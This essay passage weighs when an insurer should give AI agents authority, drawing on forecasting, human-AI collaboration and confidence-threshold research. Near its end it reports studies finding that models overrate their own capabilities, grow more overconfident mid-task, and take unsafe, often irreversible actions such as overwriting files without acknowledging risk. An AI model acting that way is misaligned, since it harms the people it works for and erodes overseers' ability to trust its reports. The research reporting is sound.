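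A 2024 experiment is often cited as evidence that AI fails when the unexpected happens. University of Cambridge researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o run a car company in a simulation of the American market, and had 344 students and executives play the same game. Players set strategy each year and tried to raise the company's value without being dismissed by a simulated board. *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (Mudassir, Munir and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o beat the best human players on nearly every measure, including product design and cost control. Then a shock like the COVID-19 pandemic cut demand and prices. GPT-4o had pursued growth so hard that it had little protection, and the board dismissed it sooner than the best students, who had kept inventory low and avoided rigid contracts.

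The best executives also lost their jobs sooner than the students, so GPT-4o failed because of a strategy that people choose too. Its mistake came before the shock, when it left no margin for bad luck. An insurer might get a different result by telling the agent to survive a 40% fall in demand. The agent can follow that instruction without knowing what will cause the fall.

Later tests cover parts of the same ability. In Li and colleagues' third game, players sorted cards by a hidden rule that changed without warning, and most of the models beat people at that too. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays small games without instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the human benchmark on 96% of the levels. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling at Slay the Spire,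 a strategy game with random card draws, to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

Given these scores, it is hard to argue that novelty or change alone makes current models fail. But strong results in games are weak evidence about shocks that may come only once, because a player who loses a game can start again and apply what it learned. A car company that goes bankrupt in a pandemic does not get another try, nor does an insurer if all the batteries it covers burn in the same summer.

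### Steps and checks

The number of steps in a task may matter more than whether it is rule-bound, ambiguous or uncertain. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (March 2026), Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues examined 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They used records of agents at work to split tasks into meaningful steps, such as changing a slide's layout, and compared success rates for tasks with different numbers of steps. Success rates fell sharply as the number of steps rose, even in software engineering, one of the areas where agents do best.

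Wang and colleagues call this number of steps "task complexity", but it has little to do with Cynefin's complex domain. They note that complexity also includes how far the parts depend on one another and how much the situation changes or remains uncertain, but they did not measure these two aspects because task descriptions give too little information about them. The study shows that tasks with more steps are harder for agents, but it does not test whether uncertain tasks are harder too.

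Task length alone could cause a steep decline in success rates. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and one mistake ruins the job, it completes a 6-step task 89% of the time and a 50-step task 36% of the time. An agent that can price a battery in six steps might therefore fail on a tax return with 50 simple entries, even if none of them is ambiguous.

Now suppose the agent can check each step perfectly and retry any failed step once. If the retry is as reliable as the first try, each step fails only once in 2,500 times, and the agent completes the 50-step task 98% of the time. Checking and retrying are probably one reason why a proof of 17 million lines is possible when an office job of a few dozen steps goes wrong. Wang and colleagues recommend breaking a task into shorter ones when an agent's success rate on the whole task is too low. This works best if someone can check the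 pieces.

For each of six problems, the table shows how new the problem was and how easily the model could learn that it was wrong. The last row comes from *ThinkingBox*, one of the tests of agents that work under written policies.

| Problem | How new it was | How the model could find its mistakes | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | Nobody had done it | An exact, automatic check of each step | Proved, with a mathematician's guidance |
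| Playing ARC-AGI-3 | New games, by design | The game responded to each action | 99.9% |
| Forecasting hurricane paths | New storms, familiar physics | Training on decades of past storms | Up to 30% better than official forecasts |
| Inventing a training method | New to the model | Slow, costly and noisy experiments | 15% of the human gain |
| Designing a test of AI for METR | A new version of familiar work | Only its own judgement | No design that staff found useful |
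| Doing a job under a company policy | Routine | Only its own reading of the policy | 66.5% in one attempt |

Whether the agent can find its mistakes before handing over its work predicts these results much better than how novel the problem is. The two most novel problems have the best results, and the routine one is far from solved. A program could check the policy jobs afterwards as exactly as Lean checks a proof, but that did not help the agent while it was working.

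Six problems, tested on different models, cannot prove a general law. Whether answers can be checked also doesn't explain every difference in performance. Lee finds in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software, although programs can check answers in both fields. Developers' choices about what to train for presumably explain part of that gap.

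The first premise is therefore true only as a loose tendency. Agents often do badly at ambiguous and uncertain problems because these problems give them few chances to find their mistakes. But AI can be excellent at an uncertain problem with plentiful feedback, such as forecasting hurricanes, and unreliable at a long rule-bound problem if nobody checks the steps.

The insurer's agent can learn almost nothing from pricing the battery for twenty years, but it can learn from estimating how hot a damaged cell gets, because engineers can burn some cells in a laboratory and compare the results with its estimates. The agent may therefore deserve wide authority over the temperature estimates and very little over the price. The disputed clause offers less scope for such checks, since a court may not rule on it for years, if ever.

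Published tests may also overstate how well AI performs across the economy, because researchers prefer to test tasks that are easy to grade. Wang and colleagues found that management accounted for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples they studied and legal work for 0.3%, although people do most of this work on computers. An insurer looking for evidence of an agent's judgement on disputed clauses will find far more evidence of how well it writes code.

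## Whether people judge better where AI is weak

An AI agent will probably price batteries badly if it gets no feedback on its prices, but a human underwriter gets no more feedback. The matching rule therefore depends on its second premise, that people decide better where AI agents are weak. The rule's defenders mostly argue from the nature of computers and human thought, but psychologists have spent seventy years measuring how well people judge.

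### The argument that judgement must be human

The argument has four steps.

1. An AI system computes its answers from past data.
2. Under Knightian uncertainty, past data give no basis for computing an answer.
3. People can reach good answers in another way.
4. People should therefore make the decisions under Knightian uncertainty.

If AI had no basis for an answer but people had no better method, the insurer might as well toss a coin.

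Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that AI only looks backward. They say a language model learns which words tend to occur together, so it treats whatever its training texts repeat most often as true. A model trained on everything written by 1633 would have described Galileo as deluded for believing that the earth moves round the sun. *Mean Articulation Machines* also argues that these models favour common patterns, and concludes that they cannot currently make scientific or strategic breakthroughs.

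But developers also reward models for correct answers, which can teach a model to prefer a rare method that works over a common one that fails. An agent can also collect new data by running a program or asking a laboratory to burn a cell. Felin and Holweg wrote that a language model cannot solve new problems, but Claude and Levent Alpöge have since found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean community certified. Felin and Holweg could reply that a proof checker corrected Claude's mistakes and that business strategy has no equivalent. That seems right, but then the obstacle is a lack of feedback, which hampers people too.

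Austrian school economists, who follow Ludwig von Mises, reach the same conclusion by a different argument. The Mises Institute's *No Country for Old Probability Theorists* points out that a language model picks each word according to probabilities, and infers that it deals in risk and not in Knightian uncertainty. That inference confuses how a model produces text with what the text is about. Someone who chooses a career by rolling a die knows the odds of each roll but still doesn't know how the career will turn out.

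The essay's remarks about insurance are stronger. To estimate the chance of a house fire, an insurer has to decide which houses count as similar. Whether a house is brick or wood matters and its paint colour presumably doesn't, but it's less clear whether the layout of the rooms does. The insurer could compare the new battery with car batteries, phone batteries or gas boilers, and each comparison would suggest a different premium. The essay calls this choice subjective human judgement, but the lack of a formula doesn't show that only a person can choose well. An agent can pick a comparison and defend it, and the insurer needs to know whether the agent's choices or a person's turn out better.

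Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Futures Computable?*, divide Knightian uncertainty into four linked problems that limit what AI can do for entrepreneurs. In the battery example, the insurer doesn't know what starts the fires (actor ignorance), and small accidents could send the market in several directions (practical indeterminism). Someone may invent a safer battery (agentic novelty), and the insurer and its rivals will react to each other's prices (competitive recursion). Townsend and colleagues argue that parts of these problems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation can reach the result faster than events do. If so, underwriters can't work out the result early either, and the argument gives as much reason to expect bad predictions from people as from AI.

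### Hunches and theories

Defenders of human judgement need to show that people have a method that AI lacks. Snowden, who created Cynefin, thinks they do. A slide in Snowden (2026), *RSGT2026 Dave Snowden Keynote*, reads "Abduction is how humans reason; computers are inductive". Induction generalises from many cases. Abduction, which Snowden also calls the logic of hunches, connects things that seemed unrelated. For example, an engineer who learns that three burnt batteries all hung on south-facing walls might guess that sunlight swells a seal, even if nobody has recorded such a failure. In Amplifying Cognition's *Dave Snowden on abductive reasoning, estuarine mapping, AI and human capability* (2023), Snowden says that people therefore don't need training data.

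But the engineer does rely on the past, having learned that heat makes materials expand. Hunches are also easy to produce and often wrong. Snowden admits that abduction makes people prone to conspiracy theories, and that when three people have different hunches, somebody still has to find out who is right. A language model can list twenty possible causes of a battery fire in seconds. Its list may be less original than the engineer's, since Epoch AI's graders found that models tend to reuse existing ideas, but researchers can test that difference in quality.

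Snowden also says that people are "really bad as individual decision-makers" and much better in groups. He often cites an experiment in which about 20 of 24 radiologists looking for lung nodules missed a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Snowden would ask a whole workforce a question, then talk to the few who saw something the others didn't. His argument supports asking many people about the battery separately, but gives little reason to have one underwriter approve the agent's quotes.

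Felin and Holweg propose reasoning from a theory as an alternative to computing from data. In the late nineteenth century, the evidence seemed to rule out heavier-than-air flight. The scientist Joseph LeConte noted that no bird above 50 pounds could fly, and Lord Kelvin declared flying machines impossible. People who believed in flight anyway had what Felin and Holweg call a data-belief asymmetry, a belief that the evidence does not yet support. Such a belief can be useful because it helps people decide which experiments to try. The Wright brothers, for example, built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes.

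However, LeConte and Kelvin also had theories, and both were wrong. Most beliefs that run ahead of the evidence stay wrong, and people mainly remember the exceptions. Felin and Holweg say that a model trained in 1633 could not have told Galileo's astronomy from Tycho Brahe's astrology, but many educated people at the time couldn't either. The Wrights could discard a bad wing within minutes of testing it. A bold theory is most useful when quick experiments can correct it, and AI also does well when it can run such experiments.

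Some defenders of human judgment point to tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and can't easily write down. For example, a claims handler may know that one local plumber always exaggerates. This is a real advantage, but it may not last. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI could record local knowledge that was once inseparable from the person who had it, which would change who ought to have control.

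### How well experts predict

In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. A clinician could weigh everything known about the case, or a clerk could put a few facts into a formula. Meehl found about twenty studies, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in nearly half the studies, while clinicians were clearly better in only eight. In a 2006 meta-analysis limited to mental health, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that formulas were 13% more accurate in the most rigorous comparisons.

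In MIT Sloan Management Review's *When People Don't Trust Algorithms*, Berkeley Dietvorst recalls that the psychologist Robyn Dawes beat experts with very simple formulas, many not even properly calibrated. One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts. Suppose an underwriter and a formula weigh the facts in the same way, and information unavailable to both causes a typical error of $400. If the underwriter's prices also vary by $300 with mood and time of day, the underwriter's typical error is √(400² + 300²), or $500.

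Meehl allowed for one kind of exception. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Novel problems contain more facts like the broken leg, which no formula includes, so people could judge them better. An agent built on a language model can read about the broken leg, though, so this argument is weaker against current AI than it was against the formulas of 1954. Meehl's comparison also provides little direct evidence about Knightian uncertainty, because researchers need many similar cases to build a formula.

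For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts about politics from 284 experts over about two decades. Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether something would rise, fall or stay the same. On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave each answer the same chance, and formulas that extended recent trends beat them. Experts who applied one big theory to everything did worse than those who combined many ideas, which casts doubt on the hope that theories will guide people through uncertainty.

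Some forecasters, including the professionals whom AI systems recently matched on Metaculus, do much better than Tetlock's experts. But an insurer's underwriter may be closer to Tetlock's experts than to those professionals.

In 2009, Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled firefighters and nurses, tried to settle when people should trust an expert's intuition. They agreed that the situation must contain regular patterns and that the expert must have had a long time to learn them with good feedback. Chess players and firefighters often meet both conditions, while people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts do not. Confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel sure without having learned anything. When patterns are weak but real, Kahneman and Klein expected formulas to do better than people, because formulas use faint clues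 consistently. Kahneman later went further and said "you should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible", which Felin and Holweg quote in order to disagree.

AI does well under much the same two conditions. Where the agent is weak because nobody can learn from the problem, experience won't have taught the underwriter much either. The second premise is more plausible where people have had feedback that AI has not. An inspector who has smelled and touched a thousand damp walls may judge the age of a leak better than an agent that has only seen photographs. But the inspector's advantage comes from practice on regular problems, so it doesn't grow as problems become more uncertain.

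### A contest over new businesses

In late 2025, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, compared AI with people on thirty technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, so no model could have seen the results in training. The researchers asked twenty models and 346 managers which project in each pair would raise more money, with each manager judging only some of the pairs, and combined the answers into rankings. Three investors with business-school training each ranked all thirty projects while on camera. The models and people all worked from the same 500-word summaries.

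| Forecaster | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| The best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| The managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% |
| The worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Random guessing would put about half the pairs in the right order. With only thirty projects, the gap between Gemini and the best investor could be partly luck (*p* = 0.063), but the gap between Gemini and the managers is too large for that to be likely. The managers were better at spotting big winners than their overall ranking suggests. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five that raised the most, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five. Several models scored about as well as the managers on this measure.

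Critics could say that this was not really Knightian uncertainty, and Csaszar and colleagues partly agree. The results came within weeks, and each project resembled many earlier ones. GPT-5 also wrote the summaries, so the investors couldn't use anything they might have learned from meeting the founders. Still, investors regularly face this kind of problem, and people often cite it as one that needs human judgement.

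### Simple rules in unstable settings

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer gives a different reason to distrust complicated models. When conditions keep changing, a simple rule that ignores most of the data can predict better than a model that uses all of it.

Suppose a simple rule charges every customer the same premium and misses the right one by $300, while a detailed model is right on average. But the insurer has only a few claims to fit the detailed model to, and chance variation in those claims typically pushes its prices up or down by $400. The average squared error is 90,000 for the simple rule and 160,000 for the detailed model. With four times as many claims, the detailed model's typical error would halve to $200 and its average squared error would fall to 40,000, making it more accurate than the simple rule. If the market changes every year, the insurer may never collect that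 many relevant claims.

Gigerenzer's best-known example is influenza. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used internet searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Engineers tested 50 million search terms and kept 45. The model had learned that flu comes in winter, so it missed the swine flu that spread in the spring and summer of 2009. Google then made the model more complicated, and it overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

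*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022), which Gigerenzer co-wrote, tested a rule that uses a single data point. The rule predicts that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal the share in the latest official count. Between 2007 and 2015, its predictions were off by an average of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google's estimates.

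The rule and Google's model differed in more than complexity, because the rule used official counts and Google's model was designed to produce estimates before those counts came out. David Lazer and colleagues found in 2014 that combining Google's estimates with the older official counts worked better than using either alone.

Even if simple rules do work better in unstable settings, that doesn't favour people, because a computer can copy last week's figure more reliably than a person can. Somebody has to notice that conditions are unstable and choose the simple rule. A person could do that, but Google's engineers had the same opportunity and made their model more complicated. An agent could also test both methods on recent data and use the better one. For the battery, neither method would help much at first, because there is no earlier data to use.

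### Why people prefer people under uncertainty

Clinicians reacted to Meehl's findings with hostility and disbelief. Many people still choose a human forecaster over a better formula, a tendency that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) named algorithm aversion. Across five studies, participants lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they also saw it outperform a person. In one setting, this happened even though the human forecasts had nearly twice as much error as the algorithm's.

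People are not always averse to algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. The paper also cites earlier findings that people trust their friends more than software to recommend books, films and jokes.

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, helps explain why aversion to algorithms depends on the problem. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, people strongly minded the first unit of error and minded each additional unit less. This makes a forecaster who is sometimes exactly right attractive, even if some of the other forecasts are terrible.

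For example, suppose a customer's annoyance grows with the square root of the error. A formula misses every premium by $400, so the annoyance is 20. An underwriter is right half the time and misses by $900 the other half, so the annoyance averages (0 + 30)/2, or 15. The customer prefers the underwriter, even though the underwriter's average error is larger, at $450. If losses instead grow with the square of the error, as in the simple model of delegation, the formula's average loss is 160,000 and the underwriter's is 405,000. In a predictable field, the formula could be exactly right every time, and the customer would have no reason to take a chance on the underwriter.

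The preference can make sense, for example when a customer walks away from any quote that isn't nearly perfect, because missing by $900 then costs the insurer no more than missing by $400. But when larger errors do more harm, the preference leads people to choose the worse forecaster, most often in uncertain fields. The matching rule is roughly what people already want in those fields, so its intuitive appeal is weak evidence that it is right.

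People also judge algorithms against a performance goal when they should compare them with the person who would otherwise do the work. Chicago Booth describes a study in which participants who learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal kept making their own forecasts, even though they expected the algorithm to do better. An insurer makes the same mistake if it rejects the agent for failing to price batteries within 5% of the true cost, then gives the work to an underwriter who can't meet that standard either.

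In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, participants were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. An insurer whose underwriters are reluctant to use an AI agent could let them change its prices by up to 2%.

The right amount of delegation may also depend on who is delegating. In *Experts, Novices, and AI*, Zhao and Gao (2025) had people with different levels of expertise delegate investment decisions to AI. When uncertainty was low, novices gained more from delegating than experts, whose expertise hindered them. When uncertainty was high, experts delegated more effectively and novices could lose more. This partly supports the matching rule, because a novice should be wary of handing uncertain decisions to an agent. But the experts did well by delegating effectively, not by keeping the decisions to themselves.

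### People and AI together

An insurer that has an underwriter work with the agent may get worse results than it would from the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). A typical result from a combination would rank at about the 41st percentile among results from the better one working alone.

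Combining people with AI beat either alone where people were better than AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than AI alone where AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same procedure for several tasks, two of which show this contrast.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

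If people and AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would classify 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews correctly. People captured most of the possible gain on the birds but made the AI's answers worse on the reviews, probably because people who can't recognise a fake review also can't tell when the AI has missed one.

In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. The matching rule recommends much the same arrangement for uncertain problems. This arrangement works well if the underwriter prices batteries better than the agent, but if the agent is better, the underwriter's corrections will on average make the prices worse.

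Later evidence is mostly consistent with this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis on 420 papers about generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI alone. The same researchers ran both analyses, so the replication is not fully independent. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples. In the Kickstarter contest, averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67.

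*Confirmation bias* (2025), however, notes that the first meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among its most recent studies, from 2022 and 2023. The review also describes a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues on cases unlike those the AI had trained on. If people are especially good at handling novelty, they should have helped there, but on three difficult tasks people and AI together still did no better than AI alone.

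Dividing up the work may be more useful than having a person check all of it. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that those experiments may also have differed in other ways. For example, an underwriter could inspect the factory while the agent reads the fire reports, and each could leave the other's part alone.

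Nearly all these experiments used tasks with scorable answers, so they can't show how people and AI would share a problem like the battery, where the right premium may stay unknown for years. They do show that giving a person the final say is not automatically the safe choice.

### Owning the result

Some arguments for keeping people in charge don't depend on whether people or AI predict better. One is the economist Peter Klein's view, reported by Baylor University, that final decisions should rest with individuals who bear responsibility for the outcome. Another is Duke Corporate Education's argument about owning a choice.

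The Mises Institute essay argues that a firm's owner who delegates a decision has still chosen to delegate it. It compares the owner to the killer in *No Country for Old Men*, who has his victims call a coin toss to decide whether they live. One woman refuses and tells him that the choice is his, not the coin's. An agent's judgement is "derived" because the agent can't change the authority that the owner has given it. Klein (2026), in *The Economics of AI*, adds that an AI can carry out tasks for an entrepreneur but can never decide whether to be one.

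*Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* (2026) replies that AI is already refuting every testable version of the claim that it can't show entrepreneurial judgement. The two sides may mean different things by judgement. The Kickstarter contest is relevant evidence if judgement means picking good ventures, but not if it means owning a firm and deciding who may act for it, because that doesn't depend on accuracy.

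On the ownership view, however, the underwriter's judgement is also only derived. The insurer sets the underwriter's limits and can change them or dismiss the underwriter. The distinction separates owners from everyone who works for them, so it gives the insurer no reason to prefer the underwriter to the agent. An underwriter does have a job and a reputation to lose, which may encourage care but may also encourage refusing any business that could lead to blame.

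The insurer also remains responsible at every level of autonomy. It pays for a badly priced battery whether an underwriter or an agent set the price, just as the state of Michigan paid the people whom its MiDAS software had wrongly accused of fraud. This responsibility is a good reason for the insurer's managers to choose the agent's limits themselves and keep the power to withdraw it, but not a reason to give the agent less authority as uncertainty grows.

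Managers who are responsible for a result need to know how weak the basis for a forecast may be. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) describes two American planning bodies that used the same AI tool to simulate cities twenty years ahead. At one, planners showed the public detailed three-dimensional images of what "will happen", and people began to treat the simulation as reality and saw less need for the planners. At the other, planners limited the detail and used ordinary charts, which kept the uncertainty visible and preserved their influence. The study was about the planners' authority, so it doesn't show which body made better plans. But an underwriter who tells the managers that the agent's 5.5% is little more than a guess still helps them, even without a better number.

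Baylor University also warns that automation can stop people from developing judgement, because they learn it by making decisions and seeing the results. If so, an insurer should leave people some decisions that the agent currently makes better. Under the matching rule, people would handle the battery, but Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that they would learn little from it. A new underwriter would learn more from pricing cars and farmhouses, where claims soon show which prices were wrong, but under the matching rule those decisions go to the agent first.

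## Whether the kind of problem can be told in advance

The third premise of the matching rule is that the kind of problem can be recognised before anyone makes the decision. The insurer needs this to divide work between its underwriters and an agent by kind of problem. Kurtz and Snowden noticed that groups using Cynefin usually agree about extreme cases and argue about the ones in the middle. In those arguments, people who like stable order want to make or enforce rules, experts want to collect data, and politicians want to talk to more people. The more an issue matters, the more people pull it towards the domain where they feel "most empowered".

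In the case of the ruined floor, the manager who runs the payment software may call the dispute clear, the engineer complicated, and the head of customer relations complex. Each label gives the agent a different level of autonomy, and each suits the person who chose it. If Kurtz and Snowden are right, labels are least reliable for important decisions, where the wrong autonomy level does the most damage. Their evidence is observations from client work, so it can't show how large the effect is.

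They also found that asking people to place items silently did not make everyone's view count equally, because people watched where the boss put things. Two groups may also disagree about the same item. In their example, one group places the internet's influence on globalisation in the complex domain and another places it in the knowable one (now called complicated). Kurtz and Snowden think such disagreement is useful because both groups learn something about their own perspective. It is less useful to an insurer, because two departments could give the same agent different authority over the same decision.

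### Measuring agreement

Kurtz and Snowden describe such disagreements but don't measure how common they are. The usual way to measure them is to have two people sort the same items separately, then compare their agreement with what chance would produce. Suppose two claims managers each sort 100 past decisions into "suited to the agent" and "needs a person". Each puts 80 in the first group, and they agree on 74 of the 100, when chance alone would produce agreement on about 68.

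But two people who each picked 80 of the 100 decisions at random would agree on about 68, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The managers agreed on 74. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement on chance they achieved. Here it is (0.74 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.19, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The managers disagree most about the decisions that matter most for safety. Of the 33 decisions that at least one manager thought needed a person, they agreed on only seven.

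An insurer could run this test in an afternoon, before giving the agent any authority. If managers often disagreed on the labels, the agent's authority would depend on who filled in the form. Even if they mostly agreed, the labels could be wrong, because two managers who took the same course might make the same mistakes.

### Mixed and changing problems

Even people who agree on the definitions face three difficulties. The first is that most projects contain several kinds of problem. In Kurtz and Snowden's workshops, when an item falls on a boundary between domains, participants cut it into two, three or four parts and place the parts in different domains.

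How much of the insurer's work is ambiguous then depends on how finely it divides the work. Suppose a household claim involves ten decisions, such as whether the policy was in force and what a carpet costs, and each has an independent 5% chance of being ambiguous. Then 5% of decisions are ambiguous, but about 40% of claims contain at least one ambiguous decision (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). A manager can count decisions to justify giving the agent more autonomy, or claims to justify giving it less, and say either way that they followed the matching rule.

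Dividing work into very small pieces can also hide a problem that is visible only when the pieces are seen together. Each of 300 windscreen claims from one village garage may fit the schedule, but 300 in a month suggests fraud. An agent that sees one claim at a time cannot detect that pattern.

The second difficulty is that a problem's class depends on what people know when they classify it. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. By the 1970s biochemists had good evidence that a chain's sequence largely determines its shape, but for decades nobody could reliably predict the shape from the sequence. In CASP, a contest held every two years from 1994, researchers tested their methods on proteins whose shapes laboratories had not yet published. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted most of the shapes about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them.

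Duke Corporate Education now classes predicting these protein shapes as a complicated problem, but in 2010 a manager could have answered yes to only one of its three questions, since a laboratory could verify a predicted shape. Nobody could work out the shape beforehand, and it was unclear whether anyone knew all the parameters that mattered. With two noes, the problem would have counted as complex and people would have stayed in charge of it under the test, even though the proteins have not changed since then.

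Kurtz and Snowden believe that some situations lack order no matter how thoroughly people investigate them. They may be right, but a complicated problem that nobody has solved yet looks much the same as a complex one. For example, the surest way to find out whether AI could predict protein shapes was to test it. The test was also safe, because laboratories could catch a bad prediction before anyone relied on it.

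The third difficulty is that conditions can change after someone has classified the problem. Kurtz and Snowden compare some boundaries between domains to a high plateau in mist, which walkers can cross without noticing until they fall off the far side. An insurer using the windscreen schedule could miss such a change. Many newer cars have a camera behind the windscreen that helps to steer or brake, and the garage may have to realign it after fitting new glass. If the schedule is older than these cameras, the agent will go on paying for glass alone. Its measured accuracy will stay at 99% because it is checked against the schedule, even though some drivers leave the garage with a camera that misjudges where the road is. To catch this, the insurer needs evidence from outside the schedule, such as garages turning its customers away, and a fixed date for reclassifying the claims.

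### Sorting case by case

The third premise is most likely to hold in extreme cases, where people hardly need a framework. For the rest, the insurer could sort individual cases by how likely the agent is to get them right, instead of by kind of problem. In 1957 the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a character instead of identifying it. A machine with this reject option decides a case only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and passes the other cases to a person.

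The threshold depends on what errors and referrals cost. Let *p* be the agent's chance of being right, *L* the loss from a wrong decision, *k* the cost of referring a case, and *q* the chance that the person who receives it gets it wrong. If the agent decides, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it refers the case, the expected loss is *k* + *qL*. The agent should therefore decide when

*p* > 1 − *q* − *k*/*L*.

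This resembles the test for asking about an unclear instruction, except that the person who takes over may also be wrong.

Suppose a wrong decision costs the insurer $1,000, a referral costs $50 of a claims handler's time, and the handler is wrong 10% of the time. The threshold is 1 − 0.10 − 0.05, or 85%. The table applies this threshold to 1,000 claims.

| Agent's chance of being right | Claims | Cost if the agent decides | Cost if the handler decides |
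|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 | $7,000 | $105,000 |
| 90% | 200 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| 60% | 100 | $40,000 | $15,000 |
| **All claims** | **1,000** | **$67,000** | **$150,000** |

With the threshold, the agent keeps the first two groups and refers the third, for a total of $42,000. The insurer doesn't need to know whether a claim is rule-bound, ambiguous or uncertain. A disputed leak may belong in the first group if the answer is obvious, and a windscreen claim may belong in the third if the photograph is blurred.

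The example assumes the handler is equally good at all three groups. If claims that are hard for the agent are also hard for the handler, and the handler gets 40% of them wrong, each referral in the last group costs $450 on average. Each of the agent's own decisions in that group costs $400 on average, so the agent should keep those claims despite its low confidence.

The savings also disappear if the agent misjudges its own accuracy. If it estimates a 90% chance of being right on the last group, it will keep every claim, and the total will rise from $42,000 to $67,000.

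### Whether models know what they can do

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task before starting it. On 1,140 short programming problems, every model overestimated how many it would solve. Most still did better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

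An insurer can correct consistent overconfidence. If past claims show that the agent is right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the insurer can read 90% as 70%. But if the agent reports 90% for easy and hard claims alike, no correction to that number will separate them. The correction also requires past claims with known outcomes, so the insurer can't make it for the battery.

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine jobs in a row. A job paid $1 if the model solved the problem and cost it $1 if it failed, so the model should have accepted whenever it estimated its chance of success at more than 50%. The researchers chose the problems so that each had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve. A model that accepted everything, or nothing, would earn nothing on average, while one that predicted perfectly which problems it could solve would average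 50 cents per offer.

The models were given the results of their earlier jobs, but some learned much more from them than others. GPT-4.1 remained overconfident and earned roughly nothing. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time. Its profits rose because it had become more cautious in general, though it was no better at telling which problems it could solve. All the models chose fairly sensibly given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high.

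In the third experiment, models did longer jobs repairing real software and estimated their chance of success after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected estimates to improve as models learned more about a job. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models trained to reason predicted their success no better than the others. An agent that accepts a claim it should have referred may therefore become less likely to give it up as it works. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may predict their success more accurately.

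Some failures give an agent no obvious point at which to stop. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analyses 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In 588 of them (23%), the agent failed without any one decisive mistake. Noticing a mistake did not help agents recover from it. Agents also took 97% of their unsafe actions without acknowledging any risk, and most of those actions were irreversible, such as overwriting files. A confidence threshold can't prevent an unsafe action when the agent is confident in it.

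### Asking for help when a mistake is permanent

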